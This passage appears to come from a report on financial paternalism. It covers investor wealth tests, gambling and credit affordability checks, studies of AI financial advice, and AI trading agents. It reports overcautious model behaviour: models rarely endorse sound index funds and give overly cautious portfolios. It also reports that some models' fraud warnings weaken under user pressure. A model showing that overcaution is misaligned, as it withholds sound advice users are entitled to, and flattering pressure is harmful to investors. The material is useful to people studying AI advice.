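Unlike that experiment, which was about patience, *Do as I Do* (Buckle and Luhan, 2023), a University of Portsmouth study, was about risk. Two hundred people in the UK each received £2.25 and decided how much of it to invest in a project. They had a one-third chance of getting their stake back plus two and a half times that amount, and otherwise lost the stake. Each then acted as a "manager" and chose how much to invest for a client, making a separate choice for each amount the client might have invested for themselves. The managers' own pay did not depend on these choices.

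| What the client would invest | What managers invested for the client, on average |
|---|---|
| £0.00 | £0.89 |
| £1.00 | £1.07 |
| £2.25 | £1.26 |

The managers invested £1.12 for themselves on average, and stayed close to that for every client. In the main statistical model, an extra £1 in a manager's own investment was associated with about 60p more for the client, compared with only 22p for an extra £1 in the client's preferred investment. Only 22 of the 200 managers always followed the client's wishes exactly. Managers departed further from a client's wishes when those wishes differed more from their own. When the difference was large, they departed further from the wishes of bolder clients than from those of more cautious ones.

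The managers were untrained members of the public with no duty to follow the client's wishes, so professionals might do better. But the small stakes make the result more worrying in one way, because losing £2.25 would not leave anyone unable to pay rent, so capacity for loss could not justify any of these changes. Clients who refused all risk, like Carla, still had 40 percent of the money invested on average.

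People are more reluctant to restrict others when they can inform them instead. In *Free to Fail?* (Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues, 2023), Americans decided whether to step in when someone was about to choose against their own preferences because of a mistake about the options. Only a minority would remove the option, while support for softer interventions was broad. The whole study had 14,000 participants, according to the University of Bergen's *Paternalistic preferences in the United States*. Participants were reluctant to restrict even someone who was plainly mistaken, and we are assuming that Ana is not mistaken.

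### Wealth tests for private investments

Governments already override some willing investors, gamblers and borrowers. American companies that sell shares privately don't have to publish the detailed financial reports that public companies do (American Action Forum, *The Accredited Investor Definition*), and the SEC restricts who can buy most of these investments. People qualify as "accredited investors" mainly by having an income of $200,000 a year, or $300,000 for a couple, or a net worth of $1 million excluding their home (Augment, *Accredited investor rule updates*, 2026). People with certain professional licenses also qualify.

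The test is a crude measure of capacity for loss. Unless Ben has a high income, he can't put even $1,000 of his $400,000 into most private offerings, though he could easily afford to lose it. Someone with $1 million can invest all of it. The dollar amounts date from the early 1980s, so inflation has gradually let more people qualify. SEC staff estimated in 2023 that about 18 percent of households did, up from about 2 percent in 1983. The SEC does adjust a separate test of which clients may pay an adviser a share of their profits. In June 2026 it raised the net worth required from $2.2 million to $2.7 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Raises Threshold for Qualified Client Status Effective June 29, 2026* (2026).

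Congress and the SEC are now considering tests of knowledge. The House has passed a bill to create a free exam that would be challenging but that a financially sophisticated person would be unlikely to fail, according to Taft's *U.S. House of Representatives Passes Bill To Expand Definition of “Accredited Investor”*. On September 30, 2026, the SEC (2026) asked for public comments on an exam of its own and on admitting accountants, financial planners and other credential holders. In Feinberg's terms, an exam moves the rule from hard to soft paternalism, because it checks whether people understand the risk and lets those who do take it. It would also remove the only protection the rule gives Ana, who could pass the exam and put all $12,000 into a start-up.

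It is hard to tell whether the wealth test leaves people better off, because those it excludes never make the investments, so there is no record of what they would have gained or lost. A good study would compare people just above and just below the threshold, and account for sellers offering different deals to different customers.

### Financial checks on gamblers

British gambling companies will soon have to look for signs of financial trouble among their biggest spenders. The Gambling Commission announced these "financial risk assessments" in July 2026. Evans (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms phased financial risk assessments launch*, gives the net deposits, meaning deposits minus withdrawals, that will trigger one:

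| Age | First stage | Once fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | £5,000 in 24 hours | £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days |
| Under 25 | £2,500 in 24 hours | £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The lower first-stage figure also covers some other high-risk groups. Less than 0.5 percent of customers spend enough to reach the £5,000 threshold, according to the Commission's statement in Wiggin's *Financial risk assessments to be introduced in stages*. The companies will use data from credit reference agencies, so most customers will not have to send bank statements. *Financial risk assessments update*, written by Rhodes (2026) for the Commission, says the aim is to identify and support people in financial difficulty. The assessment itself is therefore not an override, though a company might restrict a customer because of it.

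Asking for documents can deter people even when they have nothing to hide. In *Gambling*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Murray (2026) calls this a "chilling effect." Under the government's original proposal, fewer than 3 percent of accounts would have been assessed, and the Commission's pilot suggested that 97 percent of those assessments would need nothing from the customer. On those figures, fewer than one in a thousand account holders would be inconvenienced.

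A trigger based on spending misses people who can't afford even modest losses. Someone over 25 who deposits and loses £30 a day loses £2,700 in 90 days and stays under both later thresholds, even if the money was for rent. Spending still seems to be a useful signal. High-spending customers are two to five times more likely to show signs of debt management, according to a summary of the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026). This doesn't show whether gambling caused the debts or whether an assessment would help.

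There are no results from live use yet. Focus Gaming News reports in *British Gambling Commission hails better-than-expected results in financial risk assessment pilot* that the pilot did not affect real customers and that the Commission was still looking for ways to reduce inconsistencies between credit agencies. The Commission has also warned that poor identity checks undermined the pilot, according to Evans (2026) in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme*. Identity checks matter because someone else's credit record cannot show a customer's financial risk. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* that in November 2026 the Commission named the groups that will work on the scheme and promised to confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year.

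### Affordability rules for borrowers

Credit rules come closest to measuring capacity for loss directly. The Financial Conduct Authority requires British lenders to consider both the risk of not being repaid and the risk to the borrower before making a loan. The borrower should be able to repay without taking on more debt, missing other payments or significantly harming their finances. A borrower can't waive this assessment by saying they accept the risk.

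The evidence on outcomes is better for payday loans than for investments or gambling, because lenders' credit-score cutoffs allow a natural comparison. John Gathergood, Benedict Guttman-Kenney and Stefan Hunt (2019) compared British applicants who scored just above the cutoff for approval with those who scored just below it. The two groups were nearly identical except that one got the loan. The borrowers were willing customers who briefly had more cash, but on average the loans worsened their finances, with a lasting increase in missed payments and in overdrafts beyond the agreed limit.

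Other limits have done less good relative to how much they restricted people. After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators made mortgage lenders verify that borrowers could repay, and gave lenders more legal protection for loans below a set ratio of debt payments to income. Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon (2020) estimated that this policy eliminated about 15 percent of the affected mortgages, which were all large loans to people with high debts relative to income. They also estimated that it would have reduced defaults only slightly during the housing crisis. Whether an affordability limit helps people depends on how well the chosen ratio identifies those who would come to harm, and income and debts can be poor guides to that.

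### Whether limits keep people poor

Troy Downing, a Republican congressman, has proposed a bill that would let financial advisers help clients qualify for private investments. InvestmentNews' *New bill would let advisers unlock accredited investor status for clients* quotes him arguing that "building wealth should not be reserved only for those who are already wealthy." The objection is that a wealth test for these investments perpetuates inequality. If the rich can earn 10 percent a year and everyone else only 5, $1,000 grows over twenty years to about $6,700 for the rich and $2,700 for everyone else.

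Permission to invest doesn't guarantee those returns, because sellers of private investments tend to offer the best ones to large institutions first, and small investors may get what is left. And Ana can't stay invested for twenty years if one bad month forces her to sell. But neither point answers the complaint about respect. A wealth test treats poor people's judgment as less worthy of respect, because it forbids them to make sensible investments while letting rich people make foolish ones.

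The objection is strongest against thresholds that shut people out completely. The SEC's crowdfunding rules, which cover small public offerings by young companies, limit how much people can invest instead. Under the amounts set in 2022, someone whose income or net worth is below $124,000 can invest $2,500 a year or 5 percent of their income or net worth, whichever is greatest. Ana, who earns about $32,400, could invest $2,500. That is a month of her essential spending, so the rule is more generous to her than a six-month reserve would be, but it gives her some access without letting her lose everything. A limit based on what someone has left above a reserve also rises as they save, while Ben could save for years without reaching $1 million.

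Even a well-designed limit will stop some poor people in Ana's position from taking risks that would have paid off. None of them will be grateful that the limit leaves people like them better off on average.

### Where people go when someone refuses them

A refusal may also push people toward something worse. Suppose a share s of the people a limit stops go to another provider that does additional harm K, while the others avoid harm H. The limit helps on balance only if

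(1 − s)H > sK.

If switching to the other provider adds half as much harm per person as the limit prevents for each person who stays, the limit causes more harm than it prevents once more than two-thirds of people switch. If switching adds twice as much harm as the limit prevents, that threshold falls to one-third.

British gambling companies often warn that checks will drive customers to illegal sites. The Gambling Commission found 3,426 payments to illegal operators in the bank records of people who had agreed to share them (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Open Banking Study Tracks Illegal Gambling*). Most of the people who made these payments also kept gambling with licensed companies, so many seem to use illegal sites in addition to licensed ones, not as a replacement. The study predates the new checks, so it can't show how many people they will push toward illegal sites, and people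 who agree to share their bank records may not be typical.

The evidence from credit is more encouraging. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) capped the price of payday loans, and lenders began turning away more applicants. When the FCA reviewed the cap in 2017, it found no evidence that those applicants were more likely to use illegal lenders. Sixty-three percent of people turned down since the cap thought the refusal had left them better off. People may say this partly to make the best of being refused, but it fits the finding that payday loans left borrowers worse off.

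Switching is probably easier for Ana than for either group. She only needs a different app, or an agent built on a model that anyone can download and modify, rather than an illegal site. So s may be high, which weakens the case for refusing her. A warning and an overnight delay may do more good than a refusal if they keep her with an agent that knows about her rent.

### One limit for millions of users

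A friend who talks Ana out of a trade affects one person. A developer that sets a minimum reserve affects everyone who uses its agent, and even a fairly accurate rule then overrides many people by mistake. Suppose a million users each place a large speculative order, and 1 percent of them can't afford the loss. The agent correctly identifies 90 percent of that group and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others:

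| | Can't afford the loss | Can afford the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Flagged by the agent | 9,000 | 19,800 |

More than two-thirds of the people flagged, 19,800 in all, can afford the trade. Asking them a question takes a minute of their time, but refusing stops them from doing something that was never a danger to them, so a developer needs much better evidence for a refusal than for a question. Mill had a similar worry about general presumptions, which he thought could easily be misapplied to individual cases.

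The experiments on choosing for others give another reason to be careful about overriding users. A design team that dislikes gambling could build its own taste into a product while believing that it was protecting people. When thousands of human advisers make that mistake, clients can still find one whose taste differs, but users may have no alternative if a few companies supply most agents and copy one another's limits.

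Developers also face fewer checks than governments. British officials settled on the gambling thresholds after years of consultation and a pilot, as Wiggin notes. A parliamentary committee then questioned the regulator, which promised to publish its full evidence and method. A company can change a limit overnight in a software update without telling anyone. It could adopt similar safeguards by publishing the limit and the reasons for it, reporting how many orders the limit blocks, and giving users a way to appeal.

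Thaler and Sunstein argue that whoever designs a choice has to present it somehow. A developer who sets no limits and has the agent simply carry out orders is therefore still choosing how orders are handled and who bears the losses. The agent has to place Ana's order either at once or after a pause, and it either checks her balance first or does not. If it places every order within a second, its developer has chosen speed over reflection for a million people, including those who would have changed their minds by morning.

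This reply shows that developers can't avoid responsibility for how their agents treat Ana, which is a good reason to build in a warning or a pause. But it doesn't show that a limit she can't remove is as easy to justify as a default she can change. A default needs only to suit most people in her position, because she can reverse it. A fixed limit must also be defensible to Ana when she is informed and still insists. The best arguments for such a limit are harm to the people who depend on her, the developer's refusal to take part, and a rule she agreed to earlier.

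## What current AI systems do with the two kinds of information

Around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using AI models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), *AI Financial Advice*. Researchers usually test such advice by describing a client to a model, varying some of the facts and seeing how the recommendation changes. They don't have to decide which portfolio is right, which experts disagree about. For example, if a model gives Ana and Ben the same advice, their savings did not affect the recommendation.

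### How much one answer decides

In *One Size Fits None*, Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts and other facts varied almost independently of one another. They asked four of OpenAI's GPT models to divide each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. They trained a much simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict the advice from the client's facts. If the surrogate predicts well, it shows which facts the advice depends on. The surrogate explained 88 percent of the variation in how much GPT-4o, an older model, recommended that clients put in stocks.

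To summarize each surrogate, Ross and Lo borrowed an index that economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Let s₁ be the first fact's share of the total predictive weight, s₂ the second's, and so on for all k facts. Then

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k².

Suppose an adviser gives risk tolerance 80 percent of the weight, and savings and time horizon 10 percent each. The index is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. With weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, it would be 0.34, close to one-third, the minimum for three facts. An adviser who looked at only one fact would score 1. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, almost all of it from the 88 percent weight on stated risk tolerance.

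The newer models relied less on risk tolerance. The table gives its share of the weight when the models had no web search and when they had to use it:

| | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Cash | Cash, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 82% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 23% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | Liquid assets lead, with 30% | Liquid assets lead, with 48% |

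Ross and Lo give a range of 57 to 88 percent across most models, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini fall below that range for both stocks and bonds. GPT-5.4's cash result is the most encouraging for Ana, because an adviser should look at what she has when deciding how much to keep in cash.

When the models had to search the web for interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions, they recommended more diversified portfolios. But the three GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios, perhaps because their searches all returned the same current products. GPT-5.4's explanations improved, while GPT-4o's got worse. The GPT-5.4 family's explanations also referred more explicitly to debts and available cash.

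A high concentration score doesn't prove that advice is bad. Suppose 90 of every 100 clients could afford any loss they were willing to risk. A firm that treated capacity for loss as a ceiling would rightly base its advice to those 90 on risk tolerance, so it would score high on the index while still protecting the other ten. This probably explains only part of the result, since the invented clients had anywhere from nothing to $8.2 million in savings and up to $2 million in debt. But we can't tell from an average over 1,000 clients how a model would advise the few most like Ana.

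Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems are wrong to follow stated risk tolerance. In *Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich (2023) judged GPT-4's portfolios suitable and found that they reflected both risk tolerance and risk capacity, though they were not very sensitive to how long the client would invest. A larger 2025 study by Fieberg and others tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles. According to Ross and Lo, it found the same reliance on risk tolerance and treated it as broadly appropriate under modern portfolio theory. Merton's basic formula supports that view, but only for clients without fixed expenses such as rent.

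*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested more recent models by having GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose one of three portfolios for each of 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon had the most influence on all three models' choices. Only Claude's choices depended on how the client was employed, which is relevant to someone with Ana's irregular income, but they also depended on the client's gender. The profiles gave income but not savings or debts, so the study can't show whether the models would have accounted for a client having almost nothing in reserve. A client like Carla could not have got what she asked for, because even the safest portfolio was 30 percent stocks.

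### What models do with a client's finances

*One Advisor for the Whole World?* gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly uniform across countries, although the explanations referred to local conditions. The models also did not account for the household's balance sheet when the prompt included it. An explanation that mentions Ana's savings is therefore weak evidence that her savings affected the recommendation.

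Bakshi and colleagues described each of 100 real American households to seven models eleven times, changing only the client's 0 to 10 rating of their own willingness to take risks. Moving from 0 to 10 raised the recommended share in stocks by 48 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model. Each step on the scale added 6.4 to 6.9 points on average, whichever third of the wealth distribution the household was in. If the models had treated capacity for loss as a ceiling, the share recommended to the poorest third should have leveled off sooner.

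The models did apply a ceiling of this kind based on age. Among clients who rated themselves 10, they recommended an average of 85 percent in stocks for those under 40 and 55 percent for those aged 60 and over. Age is a reasonable guide to how long someone has to recover from a loss, but not to whether they can pay next month's rent. However, the profiles contained income, net worth and financial assets but not monthly bills, so a model could only have guessed how many months a client's savings would cover.

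Two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, recommended no stocks for every household that answered 0, regardless of age or wealth. They would follow all of Carla's instruction, including the part that leaves her savings exposed to inflation.

General advice about saving looks better. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 Americans write their own requests for help with spending and investing, including whatever they thought a model should know about their finances. They then simulated people following GPT-5.2's advice every year through their working lives and retirement. At each age, a simulated person used a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment, with the figures updated. Virtually all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, enough to cover about four months of Ana's essential spending. They held stocks mostly through diversified funds,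 and their share in stocks fell after age 45.

GPT-5.2 was much worse at telling people when to use those savings. After a job loss, it recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough cash to avoid them, and it told retirees to spend too little. Savings protect people less than they should if people are afraid to use them. A more structured request that gave fuller financial details and explicitly mentioned planning over a lifetime reduced this problem, so part of it came from what people had left out.

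What people write also affects how much risk a model recommends. Men's requests led to higher recommended shares in stock funds than women's. Choukhmane and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the gap to the content of the requests. The other third appeared when they labeled identical requests as coming from a man or a woman. An agent with access to Ana's accounts would depend less on what she thinks to mention, but it could still treat her differently because of her gender.

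### Changing only the risk answer

Because stated tolerance has so much influence, an unreliable answer can change how a lot of money is invested. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 800 of the households that the Federal Reserve interviewed in both 2007 and 2009. They gave seven models each household's 2007 finances twice, once with its 2007 answer about risk tolerance and once with its 2009 answer, and asked what percentage of its financial assets should be in stocks.

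Across all households, including the many that gave the same answer both times, the recommendation moved by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When the answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending an identical prompt twice moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the difference came from the answer, not from randomness in the models. For Ana, 30 points is $3,600, or well over a month of essential spending.

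The swings were about as large for people from the six-month Basel–Berlin retest, so the financial crisis doesn't explain them. Rewording the prompt made little difference, even with an instruction to act as a fiduciary, an adviser legally required to put the client's interests first. Clients under 40 had an average swing of 20 points, twice that of clients aged 60 and over. The younger clients changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly when they did.

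Some movement is right, because a person who becomes more cautious should get more cautious advice. To argue that the swings were excessive, Bakshi and colleagues used the true-score formula, under which a one-level change in the answer should move the estimate of someone's attitude by only about a third of a level. To estimate how each model would respond to a perfectly reliable answer, they told the models that answers to the question were very reliable. This barely changed how strongly five of the models responded. Claude Haiku 5.5's original response was 89 percent as strong as its response after being told, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77 percent as strong. If the models had discounted the answer as the formula recommends, the figure would have been 33 percent. On this basis, the swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large.

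That conclusion depends on five assumptions. Three come with the true-score formula: the error in an answer is unrelated to the person's attitude, the error is also unrelated to facts such as age and wealth, and the correlation between the 2007 and 2009 answers measures reliability. The other two are about the models: their advice changes linearly with the answer and the facts, and a model told that the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would to the person's real attitude.

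Because of the crisis, the correlation may understate reliability. With a reliability of 0.57, the figure from the six-month retest, the swings are 1.8 to 2.4 times too large. At 0.8, which is higher than studies usually find for a single question, the swings are still 1.3 to 1.5 times too large for six models but about right for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody can check the last assumption directly. A model might take the statement about reliability as a request to give the answer extra weight, which would make its normal response more excessive than it seems, or it might go on discounting the answer without showing it, which would make its normal response less excessive.

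The measured swings don't depend on any of this. A client who ticks the neighboring box can get very different advice and will probably never learn that the choice of box changed it.

### A warning and a question

Bakshi and colleagues tried to reduce the swings by telling the models that the answer is noisy. They added a line saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swings shrank, by a lot for some models and hardly at all for GPT-6.1 Sol, but the models also moved clients toward a generic middle portfolio. They now told clients who had refused all financial risk to hold 22 percent in stocks on average, up from 4 percent, and told the boldest clients to hold 6 to 8 percentage points less.

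For Carla, the line would raise the recommended amount in stocks from $16,000 to $88,000. If stocks then fell 40 percent, she would lose about $35,000 instead of $6,400. She can afford that loss, but she said she didn't want it.

After the warning, the models mostly shifted weight to age and gave little more to what clients could afford. In Mistral Large 4's advice, the variation due to age doubled, while the variation due to financial assets barely changed. Reducing a model's reliance on stated tolerance therefore doesn't automatically make its advice more sensitive to capacity for loss.

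Extra questions about particular investments were not much better. They reduced the swings for most models but also made advice more cautious and more similar across clients. A multi-item questionnaire might still work, since these questions asked about specific products.

Bakshi and colleagues had much more success with a single clarifying question. For 200 households, they showed the models an earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. The adviser asked which statement described the client now and whether the difference was a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client replied that the new answer was a mistake. In another, the client said they had reconsidered. A good adviser would ignore the first new answer and act on the second. The table shows how far the advice moved, in percentage points, averaged over the seven models:

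| | New answer was a mistake | New answer was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Advice given at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Warning that answers are noisy | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning weakened the model's response to mistakes and to real changes equally, because the model could not tell them apart. The question removed nearly all the unwanted movement and kept the response to real changes. It worked almost as well when the question and reply appeared in a single prompt, so the information mattered more than the conversation.

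The conditions were ideal, since the researchers supplied the question and the scripted clients replied clearly. A real client might say "I suppose so," and a real adviser might not ask. The question also resolves only uncertainty about what the client wants. If an agent asked Ana whether her bold answer was deliberate, she would say yes, and the results suggest that a model would then follow that answer at least as closely as before. The agent would also need to ask what she would live on after a loss.

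### Comparisons with human advisers

Human advisers also use stated tolerance, but less than some models do. In *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues asked professionals and members of the public to recommend how much randomly assigned investors should put in risky assets. Both groups responded to the investors' characteristics broadly as portfolio theory suggests, but their own characteristics and portfolios also affected their advice. In 2026 the same researchers added a language model to the comparison, and Bakshi and colleagues report that its advice was about three times as sensitive to declared risk tolerance as either human group's.

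AI systems that are more sensitive to a client's risk tolerance can be less sensitive to everything else about the client. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for ten imaginary wealthy clients. Most of the models were more cautious than the advisers and less responsive to differences in the clients' circumstances. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did.

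By the researchers' estimates, £100,000 grew to about £189,100 over 20 years under the most cautious AI advice, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation, and the cautious portfolios were only slightly less volatile over the long term. A typical adviser's fee of 1 percent a year would cut the human figure to about £190,300, removing nearly all of the advantage. Because every client in the study was wealthy, the results mainly show what can go wrong for people like Ben and Carla. A model that gives them overly cautious advice could still recommend too much risk for Ana.

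Models may be better than people at disagreeing with an enthusiastic client. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) reports on 3,360 conversations in which seven models advised investors on legitimate, risky or fraudulent schemes. Some investors asked for an honest assessment, others were already keen, and all of them pressed the models in later messages, for example by claiming to have done their research or to be committed already. None of the models endorsed a fraudulent scheme in its first reply, while 13 to 14 percent of the 1,201 people who played the adviser did.

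Pressure almost never made a model switch to endorsing a fraud, but it weakened some warnings. After one enthusiastic reply, GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those from Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. The models also endorsed good investments (ordinary index and bond funds) only 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the human advisers. That caution would not help Carla overcome her fears.

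Powdthavee's results are only partly reassuring in Ana's case. A fraud is a bad investment for anyone, so a model can warn about it without knowing anything about the client. But Ana's trade may be legitimate, and the best reason to warn her is that she can't afford to lose the money. A model that has learned to spot impossible returns could miss that.

### Models' own attitudes to risk

When a client says little about risk, a model's own tendencies may fill the gap. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave three older models a brokerage's investor questionnaire 100 times each and asked them to answer as an individual investor. They then repeated the test after describing the investor in a few words. These are the average scores, with higher numbers meaning more risk tolerance:

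| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Without a description of the investor, GPT-4o was the boldest and Llama the most cautious, with Gemini close to Llama. Calling the investor poorer than average lowered the score about as much as calling them risk-averse, although wealth is a fact about capacity for loss and the score is supposed to measure tolerance. Some of this is reasonable, because the questionnaire also asks about investment knowledge and past holdings, which often go with wealth. But the models also changed their answers about how much risk the investor was willing to take. An agent that made the same inference from account balances would assume that Ana is timid and Carla is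 bold.

Developers can change these tendencies with instructions or further training. Wang and colleagues gave the Grable and Lytton questionnaire to six small open models, and all six scored in the average range with a neutral prompt. Instructions to be cautious or aggressive moved Llama-3.1-8B's score between 21 and 31, and the score of the version trained to follow instructions between 15 (low risk tolerance) and 42 (high). Such instructions are imprecise, since "be aggressive" doesn't specify how much risk to take.

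Wang and colleagues also tried to give the models an attitude to risk defined by a mathematical rule for choosing between lotteries. Showing a model up to 40 examples of the rule's choices did not help. After training on pairs of answers, one that followed the rule and one that didn't, the models matched the rule in 85 to 98 percent of new choices between two lotteries. Ellis and Huang's agents learned something useful from just two of a person's earlier choices, so examples may fail only with small models or on this artificial task.

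Training models to seek financial risk made their answers about money more risk-tolerant, but changed their answers about health, safety, ethics, recreation and social life much less. This may be good for the hospital technician, because an agent trained to match her tolerance for risk in stocks would not necessarily become reckless with her job. But this kind of training teaches a model only how willing someone is to take risks, so a model trained to match Ana perfectly would place her bet more readily.

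### From advice to losses

The evidence that models make too little use of clients' finances is fairly strong, though newer models seem to vary widely. The harm this does is mostly unmeasured. Bakshi and colleagues say they observed recommendations, not outcomes. A client may ignore bad advice or follow only part of it, and a 15-point swing in a pension matters much less than the same swing in money for next month's rent. Choukhmane and colleagues come closer to measuring harm by simulating lifetimes, but their simulated people follow the model's advice exactly.

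Studies have also mostly not measured how agents act when they can spend a user's money. None of the models in these advice studies had an account to trade from. They mostly answered one question about how to divide up savings, whereas Ana's agent has to decide whether to place a particular $10,000 order. It might do better than those models because it can see her balance and bills, or worse because it could focus on completing the order and never consider whether she can afford it. Ellis and Huang's agents did make choices for people, but only between lotteries that didn't put anyone's rent at risk.

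Mistakes early in a conversation are a particular concern. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) examined language-model advisers that ask about a client's preferences before discussing investments. According to Ross and Lo, these advisers were as good as people at finding out what clients wanted, but gave poor advice when they misunderstood those preferences. An agent that places an order straight after asking its questions would make a trade based on such a misunderstanding.

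Evidence about financial decisions may not apply to other decisions either. Ross and Lo tested only investments, but they suggest that models could also rely on one or two facts when sorting patients by urgency, interpreting the law or advising students. They add that this failure may be harder to detect in fields without a clear standard of suitability. The technician's resignation letter is such a case, because no rule requires an agent to ask about her visa before sending it.

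## How an agent can handle the conflict

Ana could already use an AI agent to place her order. In May 2026 Robinhood (2026) opened its brokerage to customers' own AI agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT. The customer opens a separate "agentic" account, deposits money and connects the agent. According to Robinhood, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts there, but it can trade only in the separate one. The customer bears all the risk, even on trades the agent makes without asking.

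The first version handled only shares, but in Robinhood's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev described agents that also trade options and cryptocurrency. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app, for customers with no technical skill. The company also plans "Loops," standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, watched a demonstration in which the user picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and could limit how much the agent traded at a time.

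Robinhood also offers a virtual credit card for agents that shop. The three products differ in what limits the agent:

| | Where the money comes from | What limits it | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own trading agent | Separate account | The deposit | The customer can tell the agent not to ask |
| Trading agent in the app | Separate account | The deposit, and any trade limit the user sets | On by default, but the user can turn it off |
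| Agent credit card | Borrowing | A spending limit the user sets | Only if the user opts in |

Roberts reports that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents, but Robinhood is the only brokerage offering a nontechnical agent on a large scale. According to The Information, Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, mostly to experiment. By late September, they had opened over 150,000.

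### What a separate balance protects against

A separate balance is a good defense against an agent that malfunctions. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes a trading bot that sent someone $250,000 instead of a small tip. A bot with access to only $500 could not have sent more than that.

It protects Ana much less, because it caps her loss at whatever she chose to deposit. If she and Ben each deposit $10,000, they have the same cap, although she can afford to lose at most $4,500 and he can afford to lose $385,000. The deposit is another expression of risk tolerance. The cap also fails if she keeps refilling the account or borrows to trade. A credit card limit caps debt instead, because everything the agent buys with the card is borrowed.

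Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* seems to address this with the instruction "Do not deposit more than you are prepared to lose." The agreement governs employees who test a pre-release version of the in-app agent, not the accounts that opened to the public in May. The instruction would not stop Ana anyway, because she *is* prepared to lose $10,000. An instruction not to deposit more than she can *afford* to lose would be better, though she would still have to work out the amount.

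The test version of the agent could see some of Ana's savings, but it could not have worked out how long they would last. Robinhood's list of the data it sends to the model includes account balances, positions, orders and buying power, but not rent, pay or debts.

The best time to compare a user's savings with the reserve she needs is when she makes a deposit. Suppose she has $12,000, keeps three months' essential spending, or $7,500, outside the agentic account, and deposits the other $4,500. As long as the agent can't borrow, its trades can't reduce the reserve. If she loses the $4,500 and wants to deposit more, the same calculation gives a limit of zero. Checking each deposit could therefore replace checking every trade, although the agent would have to recalculate if she spent part of the reserve on something like a car repair.

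### Seven responses

If Ana deposits the $10,000 anyway, or the agent can spend from her main account, it has to respond to the order itself. The possible responses run from the least intrusive to the most:

| Response | What the agent does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Places the order | The reserve would survive a total loss, even on a pessimistic estimate |
| Inform | States the odds and what a loss would leave, then places the order | The user may not know one of these facts |
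| Ask one question | Waits for the answer | The answer could change what the agent does next |
| Offer an alternative | Proposes a smaller or more reversible version next to the original | Another version might serve the same purpose |
| Delay | Places the order tomorrow unless the user cancels | The order is large, hasty and hard to undo |
| Require confirmation | Does nothing until the user has seen the figures and says yes | A loss would break into the reserve on any reasonable estimate |
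| Decline | Refuses openly and leaves the money alone | The user's consent can't settle the problem |

An agent should choose the mildest response that addresses its particular doubt. It does not have to work through these steps in order. If Ana may have misjudged the odds, the agent can tell her what they are. If she may be acting in haste, waiting overnight is more useful than another statistic. Once she has confirmed the order knowing the facts, asking her again will not resolve any doubt.

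The size of an order matters mainly relative to the reserve. The agent doesn't need to pause before placing a $10,000 trade for Ben, but it might need to before placing a $1,000 trade for someone with $3,000.

Whether the reserve is safe may depend on a fact the agent can't see. Suppose a user with $20,000 in savings and $2,500 a month of essential spending wants to place the same trade. A total loss would leave her with 4.0 months of spending, which is enough under a three-month rule. If she also owes $3,000 that the agent can't see, the loss would leave 2.8 months, which is too little. The agent could find out which response is right by asking her one question about debts. It wouldn't need to ask Ben, whose reserve is safe either way.

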